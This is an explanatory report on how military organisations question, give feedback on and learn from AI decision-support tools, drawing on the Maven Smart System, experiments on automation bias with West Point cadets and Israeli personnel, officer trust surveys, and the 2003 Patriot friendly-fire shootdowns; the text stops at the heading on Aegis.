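# How military organisations sustain challenge and feedback about AI decision-support tools

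## What does it mean to challenge an AI decision-support tool in a military unit?

An AI decision-support tool is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and give a person information, rankings or recommendations, but does not carry out the decision. Armed forces use such tools to sort intelligence, find vehicles and buildings in satellite images, propose targets and draft plans. They depend on people to notice when the software is wrong. People challenge a tool when they question, check or reject its output before anyone acts on it. Most of the public evidence about this kind of challenge comes from the United States, Britain and Israel.

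### What the tools do

Computers have helped soldiers make decisions for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates how far an aircraft can fly from its fuel and speed. Programmers wrote the rule, the same inputs always produce the same answer, and a navigator who doubts the answer can redo the calculation on paper. The newer tools use machine learning, in which a program extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data. An analyst who doubts such a tool can compare its answer with other evidence, but she can seldom trace how the software arrived at it.

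How a user might check a tool's answer depends on the tool's task. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides these tasks into describing a situation, predicting what will happen and recommending an action. A tool may do one or several of these. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives more concrete examples. Some models recognise tanks or aircraft in live sensor feeds. Others combine radar, satellite and intercepted communications into one picture, or rank alternative plans, which soldiers call courses of action. Vendors also advertise large language models, which generate text, for drafting briefings and reports.

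An analyst can catch a wrong image label by checking it against the image. It is harder to notice that a draft report leaves out an inconvenient piece of intelligence, because the reader has to know the original material. A forecast of the enemy's next move cannot be checked against anything until the enemy moves. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for extra scrutiny of predictions, unless they rest on well-understood physics, as predictions of a ballistic missile's impact point do.

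The same authors explain that even a well-tested tool needs watching because machine-learning systems tend to fail in settings that differ from those in their training data. A model that learned to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Operators do not always notice the drop in performance easily.

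A decision-support tool differs from an autonomous weapon, which, once someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support tool leads to harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that efforts to reduce the risk of decision-support tools must concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the tools' output.

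The border between systems that support a decision and systems that act on their own is less firm than the definitions suggest. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The room for challenge therefore depends partly on how a unit sets its equipment. Having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens, does not guarantee challenge either, because people can approve things they have not examined. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when in some cases it appears to weaken it.

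### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command software is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes a platform that gathers and analyses intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. Yellow boxes on the screen mark possible targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another function proposes a weapon for each target, according to *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version, explains that Maven also carries a strike request up the chain of command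 for approval. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets (Reuters, in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026).

The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves; some 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training summit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that it is now also used for logistics, readiness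 and budgeting.

Stanley also credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. The figure shows the scale on which people now have to judge such a tool's output, but not how many proposals they rejected.

### One nomination, from image to strike

A target nomination is a proposal to consider a person, object or place for attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the American process as a cycle of six phases, which may overlap:

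1. The commander sets objectives and guidance.
2. Staff develop targets and put them in order of priority.
3. They work out which weapons or other means could produce the desired effect.
4. The commander decides, and staff assign forces.
5. Units plan and carry out the mission.
6. Analysts assess the result.

A computer-vision algorithm might mark a towed gun in a satellite image of a field beside some farm buildings. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an account of how the corps uses such algorithms, describes a live layer in Maven that shows these detections to the whole staff at once, including the field artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts. A challenge is easiest at this point. The analyst can ask whether the object is a gun at all, how old the image is, and who else uses the farm.

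If she is satisfied, staff create an electronic folder of what they know about the target. Once the folder meets the command's standards, the gun goes on a list of candidates. The commander can then choose to ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means checking whether the object matches its description in the folder. Their answer clarifies the risk, but the commander can still strike regardless of what they say.

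A board or similar body then validates the target, checking that it fits the commander's guidance and that striking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when units may use force. There is also a no-strike list of protected places, including hospitals and schools. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows why these checks matter.

The gun is then considered alongside other targets for a prioritised list, which the joint force commander approves. Specialists choose a weapon suited to the target, and trained staff estimate the collateral damage, the likely harm to civilians and their property. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Finally, an operator, perhaps in an aircraft or a gun battery, receives the order. Unexpected targets go through a quicker process called dynamic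 targeting, normally within the current day's operations.

Vetting, validation and legal review are formal challenge procedures, meaning written rules that give someone the right or duty to review, dispute or stop a decision. These reviews are not fully independent of each other, because later reviewers mostly work from the target folder. If the first analyst has accepted a plough as a gun, the lawyer may give sound advice about guns and the specialists may calculate the blast exactly without correcting the error. A nomination can therefore receive several approvals that all depend on one person's judgement of one image.

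Some of the people who shape the nomination never see it. Developers chose the images used to train the algorithm to recognise a gun. A software integrator, the contractor ECS Federal in the case of the 18th Airborne Corps, combined many companies' products into one system. Field engineers from those companies sit with the troops during exercises and some deployments, teaching them to use the software and collecting their complaints. The engineers have no say over the strike, but they, or the colleagues they report to, are the ones who can change the tool.

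### Challenge, feedback and learning

Discussions of human oversight often treat three activities as one, although they can occur separately. Suppose that snow falls and a target-detection algorithm begins to mark snow-covered farm machinery as artillery. The analyst on duty, who knows the district, rejects one detection after another and has switched the algorithm off by evening. Judged as challenge, her response is a complete success because she has passed on no false targets.

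However, she has told nobody. Every box she rejected was a near miss, meaning an error that someone caught before it caused an accident, or that happened to do no harm. If the software logged her rejections, they also count as overrides, which are recorded decisions by a user to reject or change a tool's recommendation. But if no one reads the log, the next shift will switch the algorithm on again and see the same wrong boxes.

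Feedback begins when information about a tool's errors or limits reaches people who can correct the tool, its data or its use. In the snow case, the developers might retrain the model on winter images, or the unit's staff might order a second sensor check in bad weather. Learning across units happens when another brigade, which has never seen the fault, changes what it does because of what the first one found. That other brigade may be running an older version of the software, or its staff may all have arrived since last winter.

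The 18th Airborne Corps is a real case of the first two together. Soldiers told Probasco's research team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they thought it could do better, so they took the problem to the developers, who improved its performance across different conditions. The corps was well placed to do this because development ran in 90-day cycles, each tied to a military exercise that quickly exposed failures, and the engineers were present. The account rests on interviews with people who had built and used the system, so it is good evidence that soldiers could take problems to developers but weaker evidence of how often they did. It is also unclear whether anyone outside the corps learned when to distrust the algorithm.

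Challenge, feedback and learning make different demands. Challenge needs a person with enough time, knowledge and standing to stop something now. Feedback needs a channel and people willing to put their doubts or mistakes on record. Researchers who study reporting link this willingness to psychological safety, the shared belief in a team that speaking up will not bring punishment or ridicule, and to just culture, a policy of sparing people who report honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness. Learning needs somebody whose job is to compare reports from many units. Feedback and learning become more important as a tool spreads, because one analyst's vigilance protects only the decisions she handles, while everyone else who uses the model is exposed to the same fault.

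### Why more challenge is not always better

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the user acts on a wrong output, as when the tool marks a plough as a gun and the analyst accepts it. In an error of omission, the user misses something, such as a real gun under the trees, because the tool did not flag it and nobody looked.

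Most evidence on the strength of automation bias comes from outside the armed forces. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies with a focus on health care and found that incorrect computer advice raised the risk of commission errors by 26 per cent, compared with having no such advice. Most of the studies behind that figure gave people a single task, whereas a targeting cell rarely has only one, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect there. Omission errors are the harder problem for measuring challenge, because logs record overrides but not an operator's failure to search a part of an image that the tool left unmarked.

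The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Probasco's interviews include something close to it. Soldiers at first doubted that AI had any use for artillery, and one said, with an expletive, that it didn't work. With experience, operators became more selective, disabling particular algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. The early doubters may have been right, and it is hard to tell whether they were averse in the strict sense, because that depends on how the software of the time compared with the manual methods it was meant to replace.

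The amount of challenge is a bad measure of its quality. In an invented example, a tool nominates 200 targets, of which 20 are wrong. One unit rejects 40 nominations more or less at random. On average, it removes 4 of the wrong ones and 36 correct ones, and misses the other 16 errors. Another unit also rejects 40, but concentrates on nominations made in bad weather and built-up areas, and removes 18 of the wrong ones. Both units have an override rate of 20 per cent, but the first has lost time and left real threats alone for very little gain in safety.

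Roughly, a check is worth making when p × d × H is greater than c, where p is the chance that an output is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, H is the harm the error would do, and c is the time and attention the check takes. No staff can estimate these values precisely, and the law requires some precautions whatever the result. Still, the formula can help staff decide which outputs to check and how. The chance of error rises when conditions differ from the training data, and the harm is greatest where civilians are near. A check is more likely to reveal an error when the checker has a second source than when she looks again at the image the algorithm has already marked.

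In American doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff take a similar approach to vetting. They reserve it for targets that the commander thinks analysts are likely to have mischaracterised, or that may have both military and civilian uses. They advise against requiring it for every target. The agencies have a limited number of analysts, and vetting everything would draw them away from the cases where a mistake is most likely.

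## Do military users question AI advice when the decision is theirs alone?

An analyst who doubts a tool's output may face a colleague who disagrees or a superior who has already accepted the answer. In an experiment, researchers can remove both and observe what one person does with one piece of advice. The few researchers who have done this with military participants found less unthinking acceptance than much legal and ethical writing predicts. They measured quite different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

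### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, with 702 civilians. The researchers had reasons to expect the cadets to rely on AI either more or less than the civilians. Officers work under time pressure and may know little about the technology, which could make them rely on it more. But West Point teaches every cadet something about AI and about responsible use of military technology.

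The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations, so the sample was not limited to engineers. The course director invited 529 of them in May 2025, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 45 per cent completed the survey. The civilian answers came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), which reports the same experiment, run in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The comparison with West Point included only civilians who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

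Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy. The two sides' aircraft differed in wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. Participants first did five practice rounds with no time limit and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They then did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the first five of these, they could see enough to work out the right answer. The last five were harder, and some hid one feature completely.

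In each of the ten rounds, the participant gave an answer, read a recommendation and then either kept the answer or changed it. The recommendation came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training for the conditions (high confidence) or was still being tested and trained (low confidence). The researchers also randomised whether the advice was right, which made eight kinds of advice. In a ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

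The researchers knew what every aircraft was, so they could tell correct rejections of the AI's advice from mistaken ones, which is seldom possible with override logs from real operations. They measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Switching to a wrong recommendation counted as automation bias, and failing to adopt a right one counted as algorithm aversion.

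| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Regression estimate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

### Why there are two rates of automation bias

The table gives two rates of automation bias for each group because the denominators differ. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds in total, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so they should have received AI advice in about 524 rounds. The table's figure of 516 is close to that, so it must also include rounds where the advice was right and cadets had no wrong advice to follow.

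The bottom row comes from a regression, a statistical model that compares the groups while holding other characteristics constant. Kahn and colleagues ran it on only the 870 rounds with wrong AI advice. If half of the advice in the larger totals was wrong, as random assignment implies, the cadets followed about 8 per cent of the wrong advice and the civilians about 18 per cent. These figures nearly match the regression estimates.

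The regression figures are more useful to a commander because they measure how often people go along with a tool when it is wrong. Cadets did so about one time in twelve (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 per cent) and civilians nearly one time in five (15.0 to 21.3 per cent). The intervals do not overlap, although the cadets' estimate is based on only about 20 mistakes.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Halving their denominators in the same way gives a rate of about 90 per cent in both groups, which is implausibly high if it measures how often people rejected correct advice. Many had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The paper describes a filter that kept only advice contradicting the first answer, but the totals are too large for it to have been applied. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate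 distrust of the tool from confidence in one's own answer, and it also seems to count cases where the person and the tool simply agreed. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that cadets reject nearly half of the good advice they receive, or that aversion is much more common than automation bias.

Aversion to automated advice can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

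### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education made them more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They did not train any cadets, test them before and after a course, or compare cadets who had taken one with cadets who had not. Defense One went further than the researchers in its headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

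The best evidence for the training explanation is how cadets responded to the adviser's description. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Whether it was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference to them (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). The testing description hardly affected civilians, who changed their answers in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of rounds respectively. West Point says it teaches cadets to match their trust to evidence of how well a system works, and the cadets' responses appear to reflect that teaching.

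However, advisers labelled "extensively tested" were wrong as often as the others in this experiment, so cadets gained nothing by deferring to them. The label would be similarly unhelpful to a unit whose supplier describes every product as thoroughly tested.

There are at least three other explanations for the gap between cadets and civilians. One is that cadets tend to stick to their answers whatever the advice. Averaged over all kinds of advice, cadets changed 6.5 per cent of their answers and civilians changed 11.6 per cent. (The paper's descriptive tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but a similar ratio.) Someone who never changes an answer cannot show automation bias on this measure, even if their judgement is poor.

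The counts in the table allow a rough check. If half of the AI advice was right, cadets and civilians both switched to right advice in about one round in ten, but cadets switched to wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. If the cadets had only been stubborn, they would have switched less often to right advice too. The estimate is sensitive to the exact split between right and wrong advice, but it suggests that the cadets were telling good advice from bad to some extent.

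The cadets may have managed this because they were better at recognising aircraft. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept a well-tested adviser's answer, but should reject it if they can see that the aircraft's tail is the wrong shape. If this explanation is right, the cadets' advantage came from their skill at the task, or the effort they put into it, and had little to do with AI.

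Kahn and colleagues' regression controlled for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and an index of AI knowledge and experience. The difference remained, and the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 39 per cent of a comparable civilian's. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so controlling for the scores probably removes only part of its effect. The regression is also evidence against AI education as the explanation, because participants with more AI knowledge and experience were no less likely to follow wrong advice once it accounted for whether they were cadets or civilians.

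The third explanation is that the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become part of student life. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little. Yet they attribute some of the cadets' higher scores on AI knowledge and experience to greater exposure since 2022. Surveying a new civilian sample would have addressed the problem more simply than this argument does.

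Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study gives some reason to expect education to matter. Across the full sample of 9,000, they found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Those with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards aversion. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. If that is right, a short introductory course could increase automation bias before further study reduced it. The 2026 regression does not settle the point, because it tested for a steady rise or fall with knowledge and would tend to miss a peak in the middle.

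A proper test would randomly assign new cadets to receive the training early or late, and examine both groups after the early group has trained and before the late group has. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' preparation is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The experiment could measure only errors of commission, not errors of omission, because participants always had an aircraft in front of them and a question to answer about it.

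### Soldiers judging strikes

Identifying an aircraft in a survey has no consequences for anyone. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to the real decision, with two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a replica of an AI decision-support tool that is in use for targeting, to study its effect on combat decisions. The results showed strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where the expected harm to civilians was high.

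Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, a joint study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support tool. Giving them more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have repeated the opposite assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom.

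The finding is important because so many serving personnel took part, but "no automation bias" has a narrower meaning here than at West Point. The Israeli study compared responses to a tool with responses to a human source, while the West Point study compared responses to right and wrong advice. If soldiers approved 80 per cent of the strikes an analyst proposed and 70 per cent of those a tool proposed, they would be favouring the analyst. But if only half of the tool's proposals were sound, they would still be relying on it far more than they should.

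*Black Box Warfare* presents "explainable AI" features, which show users part of the basis for a recommendation, as a way to reduce aversion and encourage more thoughtful evaluation. Reducing aversion is an improvement if users accept more of the sound recommendations, but if they accept more of the unsound ones too, the explanations have only made the tool more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues point to research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI. Designs that led users to verify an output independently did better.

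The study's findings contrast with reports from Gaza that many operators approved suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli tool that identifies suspected fighters, in as little as 20 seconds. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, quoted the paper's own mention of these reports and wondered whether people behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. That may well be so, and an experiment cannot rule it out. However, Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong.

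### What American officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers about their trust in AI. They were students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many of the American forces' future generals and admirals, and most were between 36 and 55. His paper, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), uses a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate invented profiles whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the rating.

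Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulation, and the number of civilians it killed. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 at the highest precision and 0.59 at the lowest. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest.

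The survey in *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) was small, with nearly 100 respondents who supplied more than 800 ratings. Lushenko warns that they do not represent the American forces as a whole. A month later he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students across the United States to become officers. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate ones, especially when these contributed most to the mission.

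This finding seems at odds with the caution of the West Point cadets, but the two studies do not contradict each other, because one recorded what cadets said about imaginary technologies, some of them weapons, and the other recorded whether they followed a wrong answer. Together they suggest that young officers should not be treated as a group with a single attitude to AI.

Lushenko's surveys are much better evidence of the standards officers would like a tool to meet than of whether an officer would notice a tool falling short. Respondents read how precise the technology was and how many civilians it had killed before they rated it. The person approving a target has only an estimate of civilian deaths and, in unfamiliar conditions, may have no reliable figure for the tool's precision.

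### When a tool is nearly always right

Participants at West Point had no time to get used to their AI adviser. They received at most ten recommendations from it, about half of them wrong. A headquarters would soon drop a tool that performed so badly, so the tools people use there for months are right most of the time.

Research outside the armed forces suggests that people check a tool less when it is consistently reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that users who keep finding correct answers learn that checking is wasted effort. When a tool is plainly bad on some days, its users have a reason to check it and get practice at spotting errors. The soldiers of the 18th Airborne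 Corps who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed were using a tool whose accuracy varied.

Suppose a tool is right 90 per cent of the time, so it makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs. Its users are wary and catch 70, so 30 get through. A second tool is right 99 per cent of the time and makes only 10 errors. Its users have relaxed and catch 2, so 8 get through, and the second tool is still much safer. But if the unit moves to new terrain where the second tool's accuracy falls to 90 per cent, and its users still catch only one error in five, 80 errors get through, compared with 30 for the first tool.

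Kahn and colleagues conclude from the review that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison does not quite establish this, because the steady tools were also more accurate than the variable ones were in their bad periods, so either steadiness or accuracy could have made users less alert. If steadiness was the cause, a unit could keep people alert by mixing in test cases with known errors, without making the tool itself worse.

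### Rank, teams and orders

All of these experiments gave participants unusual freedom. A West Point participant had the final word, disagreed with nobody in particular and would never meet the adviser. In a targeting cell, a sergeant may doubt an output that a colonel has already accepted. Kahn and colleagues tested cadets who had not yet been commissioned. They call for similar work with non-commissioned officers, older officers and other services, and propose laboratory experiments with whole teams.

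Some evidence suggests that officers who privately doubt AI do not reliably challenge it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports another experiment with war-college students, who each read one of five scenarios and rated their trust in the technology and their support for it. For battlefield technologies under machine supervision, support exceeded trust. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace ways of fighting that go against their own preferences. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke, he said more bluntly that military leaders describe AI as game-changing and that senior officers have been "enculturated" to support what they distrust. The experiment shows the gap between trust and support, but the explanation for it is Lushenko's interpretation.

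Sometimes the organisation tells people to accept the output, and sometimes it is right to. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of the F/A-18, a fighter that the US Navy launches from aircraft carriers by catapult. The flight manual tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" during the launch and monitor it closely, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. A pilot who kept her hands off the stick would be following a rule based on good evidence about the machine, rather than showing automation bias.

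A targeting procedure could require analysts to accept any output above a certain confidence score, on much weaker evidence. An analyst who followed that procedure might pass on many errors and yet score perfectly in an experiment like West Point's, where the judgement was her own. Kahn and her co-authors interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If that interpretation is right, better operator training would have changed little, since the commanders had already decided how much error to allow.

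## Why was one automated air-defence system questioned more than another?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that a military service's orders, training and staffing influence how far its crews question a machine. They compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, guide interceptor missiles towards them, and can fire without a human command. In their account, the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system, while the Navy taught Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement. They base this on manuals, staffing and accident reports, and did not count how often either kind of crew rejected the system's output.

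### The modes side by side

Each object that the radar follows appears on both systems' displays as a track. Before anyone fires, the crew or the software must identify the object. One clue comes from Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio signal that asks an aircraft for a coded reply.

| Task | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identify by hand | The operator labels a track friend, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions | The same |
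| Identify automatically | One mode labels the tracks | The crew can switch on separate rules that send IFF queries in a chosen area, label tracks, or clear false tracks from the display |
| Propose a shot | Semi-automatic mode ranks the threats, and the operator must fire | The "Auto SM" rule alerts the crew to threats, and the crew must fire |
| Fire automatically | Automatic mode fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a person stops it | The "Auto-Special" rule does the same |

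The last two rows differ in what happens when an operator is unsure and does nothing. No missile is launched if the system only proposes shots, but one is launched if the system fires automatically. Switching from the first mode to the second therefore moves the burden of acting from the person who wants to fire to the person who has doubts.

Aegis offers more settings between manual and automatic control than Patriot, because its crew can turn on the identification rules one at a time. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. He complains that it left operators few points at which to influence the decision to engage.

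### How automatic fire became Patriot's default

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode, which engineers had borrowed from an earlier defence against nuclear missiles. The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's attitude. Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came in too fast for an operator to handle each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic.

Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war. He says the Army nevertheless came home "very full of itself" about Patriot, then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers, but it had no effect. By 2002 official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

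### Three incidents in 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, killing three men. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* named them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams of Britain's Royal Air Force and Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy.

Main and Williams were flying a Tornado back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path met the software's criteria for such a missile. An IFF query brought no reply.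 The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched, as the rules of engagement for self-defence allowed.

The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, probably a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the air traffic around it. The board thought that if the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft's path changed.

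A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one and fired a missile at the battery.

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units started keeping their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any engagement. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and homed in on White's F/A-18.

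US Central Command instead said that a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and notified the air-defence headquarters, which wrongly designated the jet's path as a missile track. The command's summary appears in a news report collected by the AI Incident Database.

A different safeguard therefore failed in each shootdown. In the Tornado case, a crew examined the track and approved the shot because the track was mislabelled. In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley is right, an improvised second check failed because the man giving the order had forgotten, or never knew, what that order would trigger.

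### What the investigators blamed

Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The RAF board listed that failure too, along with Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. Programmers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles found all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

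The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. It blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three weaknesses. First, identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach was designed for heavy missile attacks and did not suit a war in which, over 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties.

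These numbers help explain how crews could trust a system that was so dangerous to their own side. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so the system almost never shot down a friendly aircraft. But American Patriot units made only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, killed friendly airmen. An operator deciding whether to fire needs the 18 per cent figure, because it measures how often an engagement is a mistake. It is only a rough guide because there were so few engagements, but it is far too high to justify unquestioning trust.

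Hawley's team spent much of 2004 investigating how crews had come to trust Patriot so much, at the request of the general in charge of Army air defence. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified tracks. Later software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the information never reached operator training or tactics, so crews could go on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

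Patriot crews' training gave them little practice at recognising when the system was wrong. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Crews rehearsed air battles much as they rehearsed setting up the equipment, and units judged them on how well they performed the routine. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The board concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with such limited training.

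The Army board nonetheless recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, arguing that he had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Hawley had an interest in the outcome because he had predicted it in 1992. His description of a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question" also closely follows the RAF board's wording. But the Defense Science Board and the Army's board of inquiry criticised the training in much the same way. "Without question" may be too strong, because a television reporter who was with a Patriot battery, quoted in another AI Incident Database entry, described operators seeing spurious missile tracks and wondering whether they were real. At least some crews had doubts, but a battery with poor communications and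 a minute to decide could do little to resolve them.

### How the Navy runs Aegis

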